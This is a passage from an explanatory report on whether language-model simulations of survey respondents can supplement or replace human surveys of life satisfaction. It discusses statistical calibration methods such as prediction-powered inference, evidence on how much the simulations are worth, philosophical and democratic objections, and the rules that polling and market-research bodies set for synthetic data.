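Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated answers. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that simulated answers resemble human ones in one setting, then trusts them without adjustment in a similar setting. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploring ideas but too weak to confirm a finding. In statistical calibration, the researcher asks some real people the question being studied and uses their answers to correct the simulation.

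The best-known version is prediction-powered inference. To estimate a country's average, it combines a large set of profiles with a smaller human sample:

estimate = average simulated answer over all profiles + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

Suppose a census provides 50,000 profiles, and the model's answers for them average 6.2. The researcher interviews 500 people chosen at random. Their answers average 5.6, while the model's answers for the same people average 6.1. The model's average is 0.5 too high for this group, so the corrected estimate is 6.2 − 0.5 = 5.7.

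The model's overestimate cancels out, and would do so even if it were three points for everyone. The model only raises the estimate from 5.6, the result of the interviews alone, to 5.7. This increase adjusts for the 500 people having, by chance, slightly less favourable profiles than the country as a whole (6.1 against 6.2).

Pollsters have long made similar adjustments by weighting, or counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. A language model is therefore worth adding only if it predicts answers better than weighting or a regression on the same facts.

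*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions, including that the human sample and the larger set of profiles come from the same population. Every country therefore needs its own human sample. In the 64-country benchmark, older models put satisfaction too low in Latin America and too high in sub-Saharan Africa, so a correction measured in Colombia would raise the estimate for Ethiopia, which was already too high. For the same reason, interviews in a capital city can't correct the figures for the countryside.

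The model also must not have been trained on the answers in the human sample. If it has, its errors on that sample will look smaller than they are elsewhere, a mistake called double-dipping. Song and colleagues showed that this made the margins of error too narrow in data on house prices. Newly collected answers avoid the problem, but published World Values Survey data may not.

Finally, every profile in the large set must contain all the facts the model uses. This rules out most of the detailed profiles in the wellbeing studies, which include attitudes as well as the demographic facts found in a census.

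The method cannot correct for people who never answer. If the least satisfied people refuse to take part, and nothing in their profiles distinguishes them, both the corrected estimate and the ordinary survey average will be too high.

### How many interviews the correction saves

The correction works better with a weight, *λ*, that sets how much influence the model has:

estimate = human average + *λ* × (simulated average over all profiles − simulated average in the human sample)

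With *λ* = 1, the formula is the same as before, and with *λ* = 0 it uses only the human answers. In the example, *λ* = 0.3 gives 5.6 + 0.3 × (6.2 − 6.1) = 5.63. The researcher uses the human sample to measure how closely simulated answers track real ones from person to person, and sets *λ* accordingly.

With the best *λ* and an unlimited supply of profiles, the model removes the part of the sampling variance that it can predict. That part is *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real answers among people in the country. A sample of *n* people is then as precise as a larger one:

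effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

| Correlation | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|
| 0.14 (Qwen on life satisfaction and happiness, in Wang's study) | 1,020 |
| 0.21 (Wang's regression on five facts, median of 42 questions) | 1,046 |
| 0.50 | 1,333 |
| 0.55 (the best statistical models of life satisfaction, with about 450 facts per person) | 1,434 |

At a correlation of 0.14, the simulation saves 20 interviews in 1,000, and a simple regression might save more. Newer and larger models may do better, but the last row is a reasonable estimate of the upper limit. Reaching that limit would require facts that no census collects.

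A poorly chosen *λ* can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the correlation is 0.14 and the simulated answers have half the standard deviation of the human ones. With *λ* = 1, the variance of the differences between real and simulated answers is 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.14 × 0.5 = 1.11 times that of the real answers. The 1,000 interviews then give only as much precision as about 900 would on their own, so the researcher would do better not to use the simulated answers.

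*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on three questions from American surveys: what people had eaten in the past day, how their standard of living compares with their parents' at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The researchers used small models to simulate answers in four ways, then corrected them with the answers of 100 people.

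| | Without correction | *λ* = 1 | Best *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimate | 35% to 86% | 7% to 19% | 3% to 5% |
| Average change in effective sample size | – | −32% to −43% | +1% to +7% |

The fall in error from as much as 86% to about 5% comes mostly from the 100 people, whose answers alone would have given a fairly accurate average. Adding the simulated answers was equivalent to surveying one to seven more people on average, and 14 more in the best case. On the standard-of-living question, the closest of the three to wellbeing, it was equivalent to surveying one to six more.

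Krsteski and colleagues also looked at how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its output. For the diet question, the error was smallest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and kept 80% for the correction.

Other results are only somewhat better. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 more human decisions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) has the most favourable result, with simulated predictions in one setting worth almost 50% more participants. The prospects for life satisfaction are poorer because it is so hard to predict. Wei and Zhu (2026) argue in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that weak predictions are still useful because they show where human measurement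 remains indispensable.

Hullman and colleagues also object that measuring the model's error reliably takes a reasonably large human sample, which may be enough on its own. A sample of 1,000 interviews is almost certainly enough to estimate a country's average life satisfaction.

### When there are only a few interviews

Prediction-powered inference increases the effective sample size by a percentage, so it adds almost nothing to a very small sample. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the simulation as a fixed number of extra people. A simulation is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of an estimate from *r* randomly chosen people. Combining it with *n* interviews, using the right weights, gives an estimate worth *n* + *r* respondents.

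They apply the idea to the share of people who choose each answer, but it works for averages too. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, a random sample of *r* people typically misses the true average by 2 ÷ √*r*. A simulation that is typically off by 1 point is therefore as accurate as a random sample of 4 people. An error of 0.5 points matches a sample of 16, and an error of 0.2 matches a sample of 100. In Wang's study, the small Qwen model's error of 1.8 points roughly matches a sample of one person, while the average of neighbouring countries, with an error of 0.6 points, matches a sample of about 11.

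Current models do better than that. Across 961 questions from older surveys, 16 models were worth 6 to 23 respondents each. On 250 new poll questions, mostly from the United States and Western Europe, they were worth 7 to 49. The best model was worth only 13 to 17 in the survey collections that cover mainly Africa, Latin America and a wide range of other countries. Another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10 respondents, more than any of the five open models.

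Adding 23 people to a sample of 20 helps considerably, but adding them to a sample of 1,000 makes no practical difference. The method also gives no guarantee for any single question. Half of the best model's total squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst, and a researcher with 20 interviews would have trouble telling whether their question was among them. Prediction-powered inference avoids this risk because its correction comes from answers to the same question.

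Using several models hardly helps, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All 16 together were worth 25 respondents, and the best one alone was worth 23. Adding real survey results to the prompt helped much more. On weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents alone and 33 when combined with 12 other models. It was worth 38 with the results of three other questions from the same survey in its prompt, and 50 with the results of half the survey.

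The gain was larger still for groups within a population. When the prompt included the national result, the same model's estimates for groups such as women or young people went from being worth the answers of 27 group members to being worth those of 163. A model that overestimates the figure for the whole country usually overestimates it for each group too, so giving it the national figure removes much of the error. A statistical office could therefore measure national life satisfaction with a proper survey and simulate only the differences between regions or age groups. It would need to test this first, because the evidence comes from American polls, mainly about politics, and the model that simulated regional happiness within China got the differences badly wrong.

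Asking fewer people every question is more efficient than leaving some questions entirely to the model. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, Bang and colleagues compared asking 50 people every question with asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the rest. When combined with answers from Claude Fable 5.2, the first design was equivalent to 81 respondents overall and the second to 72.

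### Checking one result and trusting another

A correction applies only to the quantity it was calculated for. Subtracting half a point from a country's average doesn't correct the share of people who answer 4 or lower, or the gap between rich and poor. When Krsteski and colleagues applied a correction calculated for the whole population to seven subgroups, the error shrank for six but grew from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The method can also correct shares, group differences and regression results, but each needs its own correction, calculated from the human answers.

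Errors that cancel out in a country's average can still distort the estimated gap between groups. If a model overestimates graduates' satisfaction by 0.3 points and underestimates everyone else's by 0.3, the gap will be 0.6 points too large. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment in which 90% of a model's labels were correct, yet 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

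The climate experiment that Li and Ji simulated shows the same problem with treatment effects. Participants had received either no intervention or one of 11, such as writing a letter to a future generation. The researchers compared how well three language models and two regressions predicted people's answers about climate change, and then how well they predicted the interventions' effects on those answers. The comparison also covered actions, measured by a task participants could do to have trees planted.

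The models' average error for individuals was 7% larger than the regressions'. Their error for the effects of the interventions was more than twice the regressions', at about 9 points against 4.3 on a 100-point scale. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of just 0.10.

Li and Ji also compared prompts by how closely the simulated answers matched those of people who had received no intervention, as a researcher would before running an experiment. In all three models, a prompt that included the answers of similar people gave the best match, but it increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that made the model reason through a theory of environmental values reduced that error in eight of nine. A researcher choosing a prompt by the match alone would not have consistently picked it.

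One cause seems to be that the models inferred people's behaviour from their beliefs. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with the tree-planting task. In GPT-4o mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 to 0.75, depending on the prompt. Telling the models to loosen this link did not reliably improve their predictions of behaviour.

The models were small and are now old, and climate attitudes may be a special case. However, two smaller experiments on the same subject also found no consistent relationship between the two kinds of accuracy. Wellbeing research could easily have the same problem. A ministry that wants to simulate how a cash transfer would affect life satisfaction should test the model against a real cash-transfer experiment, because a model that closely matches last year's survey could still get the effect badly wrong.

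## Arguments about whether simulation can replace asking people

If a future model could predict every country's average life satisfaction to within a tenth of a point, people who oppose simulation only because it is inaccurate would have to reconsider. Others would still object, because they think asking people does more than produce a number. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between practical obstacles, which better models might overcome, and intrinsic ones, which would remain. It reviews 16 papers and commercial products that explore replacing human participants with language models, and classes ten as in favour, five as mixed and one as critical. The most common reason for replacing people was speed or scale, which 14 of the 16 mentioned.

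### Forecasts and measurements

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether opinion polls are measurements or forecasts. A forecast predicts a quantity nobody knows yet, such as a candidate's vote total, while a measurement puts a number on something that already exists. Forecasters don't need to talk to anyone, and some predict elections from economic growth and the president's approval rating. Pollsters also use models to correct for unrepresentative samples, and Recht suspects they could drop the interviews and still predict the result well, although they would no longer be measuring opinion.

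Election forecasts can be checked against the vote count, but no later event reveals how satisfied Kenyans were with their lives in 2026. The closest thing is a survey, so a simulated average is a forecast of what a survey would find. If the simulation replaces the survey, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Researchers could check whether the simulated figures predict something else, such as emigration, but people leave a country for many reasons besides dissatisfaction.

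Many good measurements are indirect, so the lack of an interview isn't a problem in itself. We infer temperature from the height of the liquid in a thermometer because the liquid expands as it warms. A language model has no such connection to the people in its profiles. If the harvest fails in northern Ghana, farmers may report lower satisfaction within weeks, but the model's answers will stay the same until somebody changes the profiles, the prompt or the model.

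Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic disagreements are all about measurement and interpretation. Recht cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of economic trials surprisingly well. Recht's assessment of the models is too generous for life satisfaction, which a regression predicted better than they did in the 64-country benchmark. Recht is also unsure what it means to measure public opinion, since a survey percentage doesn't show what people meant by their answers. Neither better simulations nor larger surveys would solve that problem.

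### What researchers would use simulation for

Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who built that benchmark, oppose replacing human respondents with models, both on principle and because of the evidence. They say that "only human self-reports can reveal how people experience their own lives". They still accept using models to generate hypotheses, flag odd changes between survey waves and make provisional estimates where data are scarce.

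Abdel Haq and colleagues are more optimistic. Their "revelation conjecture" is that a model's choices contain information about human preferences. In its weakest form, the conjecture is only that estimates from the model's choices and from people's choices are statistically related. In its strongest form, the two sets of estimates match apart from sampling error, but even this does not require the model to understand what a life is like.

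They therefore see models as a cheap complement to existing methods, "not as a substitute for human data", and think models could extend research to populations that surveys can't easily reach. But they also say the conjecture may hold for some populations and fail for others. Their results on choices between lives came from Americans, so those results provide little support for using the method on people nobody can survey.

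The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) commissioned a task force on AI, with 13 members from universities, polling firms, technology companies and the US Census Bureau. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), ranks three uses of synthetic respondents from least to most risky, starting with testing a questionnaire before fieldwork, then filling gaps in human data, and finally replacing people altogether. The task force avoids the term "synthetic sample" because no people are sampled. Its members also question whether generated answers count as public opinion, and see no consensus on when, if ever, such answers can replace human ones.

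Testing a questionnaire is the easiest use to defend. Researchers can have a model fill it in hundreds of times and find, for example, that people without children get stuck on a question about their children's school. Rothschild and colleagues add that simulated answers may suggest which groups a survey should sample more heavily. But a model reads fluently, so its answers could easily fail to show that a farmer with two years of schooling finds a scale from 0 to 10 confusing. Researchers would still need to try the questions on people like that farmer.

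Using models to choose which ideas to test on people is difficult because models often predict effects that human studies don't find. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. If 20 of 100 ideas work, a model with those rates would produce significant results for about 16 of them and about 66 of the other 80, so a researcher might as well choose at random. Some of those 80 may have real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. The predicted size of an effect seems more useful. It correlated with the human result at roughly 0.5 to 0.85 in two large collections of experiments, although the models overestimated the sizes.

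Whether simulation is acceptable also depends on how the results will be used. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviews Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher whose team wrote guidelines for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. Novelli accepts simulated groups for internal brainstorming but not for a decision such as whether to join an alliance, and he rules them out for learning how people make sense of politics. Applied to wellbeing, the same approach would allow a ministry to simulate reactions to a draft leaflet but not to use simulated responses to choose which region gets a clinic.

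### Who is the authority on a person's life

Respondents answer a life satisfaction question by giving their own verdict. If a woman thinks about her life and honestly answers 8, nobody else can correct her to 5. Her sister or a model might have predicted 8 beforehand, but the prediction is right only because it matches her verdict. People don't have this authority over their cholesterol level, which a laboratory can measure better than they can.

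People don't always say honestly how they judge their lives. Some give a stranger a more cheerful answer than they would give a friend. Pataranutaporn and colleagues accept that a model might occasionally estimate some aspect of wellbeing more accurately than the person reports it. To show this, a researcher would need better evidence about the person, much of which would come from asking again, perhaps anonymously or on several days.

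This authority matters most when a decision concerns one person, such as what care an elderly patient should receive. A finance ministry that wants a national average doesn't need to ask every citizen, and surveys already question only a small sample. For averages, people's authority is a reason to keep checking simulations against real answers, but an accurate simulation could still be useful.

Wellbeing is also broader than satisfaction, and under most philosophical theories people can be mistaken about their own good. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains much more pleasure than suffering, and people can misremember how they felt. According to desire theories, a life goes well if people get what they want, or what they would want if they were well informed. According to objective list theories, things like friendship, knowledge and health are good for people whether or not they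 want them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have long gone without may learn to want little, and so report contentment in terrible conditions.

A woman whose parents kept her out of school might rate her life at 8 when it is in fact going worse than she thinks. A model that predicts her answer correctly will also give 8 and repeat her mistake. A model that gives 5 because she lacks schooling is assessing her life by a standard she may not share, rather than simulating her answer. Such assessments can be useful, and the Human Development Index is one, but the United Nations publishes its formula so that people can dispute it. The models in the 64-country benchmark gave education too much weight without anyone deciding that they should.

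People are also good authorities on what they value, but often not on what causes their satisfaction. Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that someone may rank relationships above income and then take the better-paid job. Perhaps the stated ranking was wrong, or the person needed the money and now regrets the choice. An interviewer can ask which it was. A model can give a plausible reason, but it would be a guess about people in similar situations.

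### Recent events and people who write little online

A model's training text ends at a certain date, so its answers keep reflecting the attitudes of that time. Agnew and colleagues call this "value lock-in". For example, a model trained before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' concerns about privacy changed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March of that year.

This objection is weaker than it was in 2024, because companies release new models every few months and many models can search the news. But the news may report an event long before anyone knows how people have responded to it. After a flood, satisfaction might fall sharply, or help from neighbours might limit the fall, and researchers would run a survey to find out which. Giving a model recent news doesn't reliably fix the problem. When one simulation of the 2026 midterms included it, the results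 moved in the right direction but much too far.

Private events such as a divorce or bereavement are less of a problem when simulating national averages, because they hardly change those averages from one year to the next. Changes of opinion that many people share are harder to capture. If young adults in a country gradually stop thinking that a good life requires marriage, a model trained on their parents' writing may not reflect the change for years.

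Simulating people who write little online is a more lasting problem. Agnew and colleagues cite evidence that models most readily simulated liberal, highly educated and well-paid people, and had difficulty simulating older, religious or widowed people. Rothschild and colleagues expect simulations to be least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to reach. They offer no data, but the larger errors in poorer countries are consistent with their expectation.

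A model may learn about such groups mostly from outsiders, such as aid agencies and anthropologists. Crockett and Messeri warn in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* that simulated participants could make researchers believe their findings apply more widely than they do. A researcher who simulates respondents from 60 countries by naming each country in a prompt may feel less need to visit any of them.

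*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* replies that this criticism is correct but incomplete, because models can also make it easier to study a wider range of real people. Neither side defends replacing participants, so they disagree less than the two titles suggest. But the reply also lists marginalised communities' resistance to conventional recruitment as a barrier that models could lower. Some communities refuse to take part in research for good reasons, and simulating their views would bypass that refusal.

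### Real surveys have gaps too

Supporters of simulation can fairly answer that many surveys are poor. In some European countries, most people now decline to take part, and household surveys usually miss people in prisons, care homes and shelters. Even careful translations can change a question. For example, the German word for "happy", *glücklich*, can also mean "lucky". *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (European Survey Research Association, 2026) warns that the quality of opinion polls is declining as online surveys without random samples spread.

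These flaws could make a good simulation look bad. Suppose 40% of the people a survey contacts agree to answer and rate their lives at 7 on average, while the other 60% would have averaged 6. The true average is 6.4, but the survey reports 7. A simulation that gave 6.0 would be closer to the true average than the survey is, yet a researcher who used the survey as the benchmark would record the simulation as off by one point.

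But nobody could know that the simulation was closer without finding out about the missing 60%. Survey researchers can do this by, for example, returning several times, offering money or comparing respondents with census records. A simulation built on survey profiles also leaves out the people the survey missed. So the flaws of surveys don't show that simulated answers are better.

The case for simulation looks stronger where governments obstruct surveys. In a policy adopted in February 2024, the World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR, 2024) described the rise of authoritarian regimes as a threat to opinion polling. A researcher abroad could simulate survey answers from a closed country without anyone's permission and without putting respondents in danger. However, the same governments often censor what people write, so much of the available text may come from officials and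 exiles. A ministry that doesn't want to hear complaints could also use simulation to claim that its citizens are satisfied without asking them.

### Having a say

Asking people can also give them some influence. Agnew and colleagues base this argument on Sherry Arnstein's work on public planning, in which participation means that people without power gain some. They add that participants can withhold information, drop out, complain, or report unethical research to a regulator or a newspaper. A synthetic respondent does none of this on anyone's behalf, so control shifts from participants to researchers.

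Agnew and colleagues' argument mainly concerns AI development and user research, and it applies only weakly to an ordinary wellbeing survey. A person who rates their life at 6 has no influence over the questions and usually never hears what happened to the answer. If the government ignores the results, the respondent gains nothing except perhaps the feeling of having been heard. Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise consultations that involve people without giving them any power. Their argument is much stronger when the answers help decide something, such as what a city's wellbeing budget should pay for.

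Discussion can also change what people think. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample answers questions, spends a day or more discussing them with one another and with experts, and then answers again, often with changed opinions. A model might one day predict the second set of answers, but if it replaced the poll, the participants would not have heard each other's reasons or had a chance to reconsider. A court would face the same problem if it replaced juries with software that predicted their verdicts almost perfectly, because no jury would have judged the case.

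Predictions could also affect the opinions they are meant to describe. In Karpas's article, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, worries that leaders will learn what the public thinks from AI and then reflect it back to the public. If a government announces that its citizens value economic security above all, some may come to believe that everyone else does.

The same loop could arise in AI development. Agnew and colleagues note that several AI companies want the public to help decide how future systems should behave, while some researchers propose using models in place of human participants. Suppose a company asks its current model, instead of the public, what people want from life, and the model gives too little weight to freedom, as the older models did in the 64-country benchmark. If the company trains its next model on those answers, that model will repeat the mistake,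 and the agreement between the two models will look like confirmation.

Simulation also raises questions of consent. The Insights Association, an American trade body, says in its guidance *Code in Action* that participants might not reasonably expect researchers to use their answers to build simulated respondents. People who described their health, faith and finances to the World Values Survey in 2017 could hardly have foreseen that researchers would send their profiles to commercial language models. The survey publishes its data for research without names, so the risk to each person is probably small. A digital twin is more worrying, because it could "answer" a question that the real person had refused to answer.

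### Letting people define a good life

The World Bank's Voices of the Poor project shows what researchers can learn from open fieldwork. In 1999, research teams met about 20,000 poor people in 23 countries, mostly in small groups. They asked people to describe a good life and a bad one, and noted the local words for each. The groups also discussed their main problems, the institutions they dealt with, and relations between women and men.

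Many of the answers were expected, such as enough food, good health and safety. But people also spoke about dignity, being able to help others, and the humiliation of dealing with rude or corrupt officials. A fixed questionnaire leaves no room to follow up on such answers. If someone says a good life means respect, an interviewer can ask whose respect, and what happens to people who lose it. Novelli makes a similar point about focus groups, where researchers can learn something from silence and embarrassment that no transcript of a simulation contains.

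Agnew and colleagues give a more philosophical reason for meeting participants, which is that researchers interpret an answer partly by imagining themselves in the participant's place. In their example, an alien wanders into a laboratory and presses "2" on a preference scale. The researcher can't imagine being the alien, and so has no idea whether it prefers anything. A language model's "2" raises a similar problem, although its answers are much less mysterious than the alien's because it was trained on human writing. The example also suggests why fieldworkers need time in an unfamiliar culture before they can interpret what people tell them.

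Voices of the Poor also had limits. The organisers chose the topics and places, the people who wrote the final books chose which quotations to print, and confident people can dominate a group discussion. The project also did not produce representative percentages for each country, as a standard questionnaire with a random sample can. Open fieldwork is best for finding out which questions to ask, and a survey can then establish how common each answer is.

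Current models could probably list the same themes, since the results are public. Only fieldwork could show whether a model was right about a community whose ideas about a good life nobody has written down.

Models may be more useful for making fieldwork cheaper than for replacing it. Rothschild and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,200 participants in which an AI interviewer's follow-up questions made open-ended answers more specific and detailed. In another study, with 399 participants, AI interviewers did worse than human interviewers on sensitive questions. It would be reasonable to have software ask thousands of people what they value and have human interviewers talk to those with painful or complicated stories.

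### What professional bodies require

Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), as amended in June, only human beings count as participants, and researchers should not use the words "poll" or "survey" for data created with AI, such as answers from 1,000 synthetic Ghanaians. Researchers may still generate such answers, but they must explain how they did so and report how many human responses they have. If a study mixes people and synthetic respondents, its description must make this clear.

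Two months later, an organisation admitted that it had made up several polls as a "short-term social experiment", after at least one news outlet, some polling websites and a political candidate had shared them. The journalists and the candidate evidently could not tell from the numbers that nobody had answered, which shows why labels matter. AAPOR (2026) condemned the deception and stated that legitimate polls rest on responses from the public.

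The market research industry has looser rules. More than 60 associations in over 50 countries back the ICC/ESOMAR (2025) code, which comes from the International Chamber of Commerce and a global association of researchers. Researchers must tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas and how much human oversight there was, and must tell the public if AI or synthetic data played a significant role in published findings. The code doesn't reserve the word "survey" for human answers, but it requires researchers to reflect the target population as accurately as possible and to be open about gaps in their data. Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252* reports that the international standard for research agencies now also includes requirements for AI policies and monitoring. More than 400 agencies hold certificates under it.

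The World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR) appears to have no specific rules on synthetic respondents. It adopted its code, WAPOR (2021), a year before Argyle and colleagues introduced the term silicon sampling. In a separate statement on access to data, WAPOR argues that social science gives a voice to everyone in a community and objects to attempts to stop data collection. The statement doesn't mention simulation, but a government that replaced its surveys with synthetic respondents would also be stopping data collection.

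These codes apply mainly to the organisations' members and to companies that choose to follow them. A ministry that simulated its citizens' answers in-house could still publish the result as a survey unless national law prevented it.
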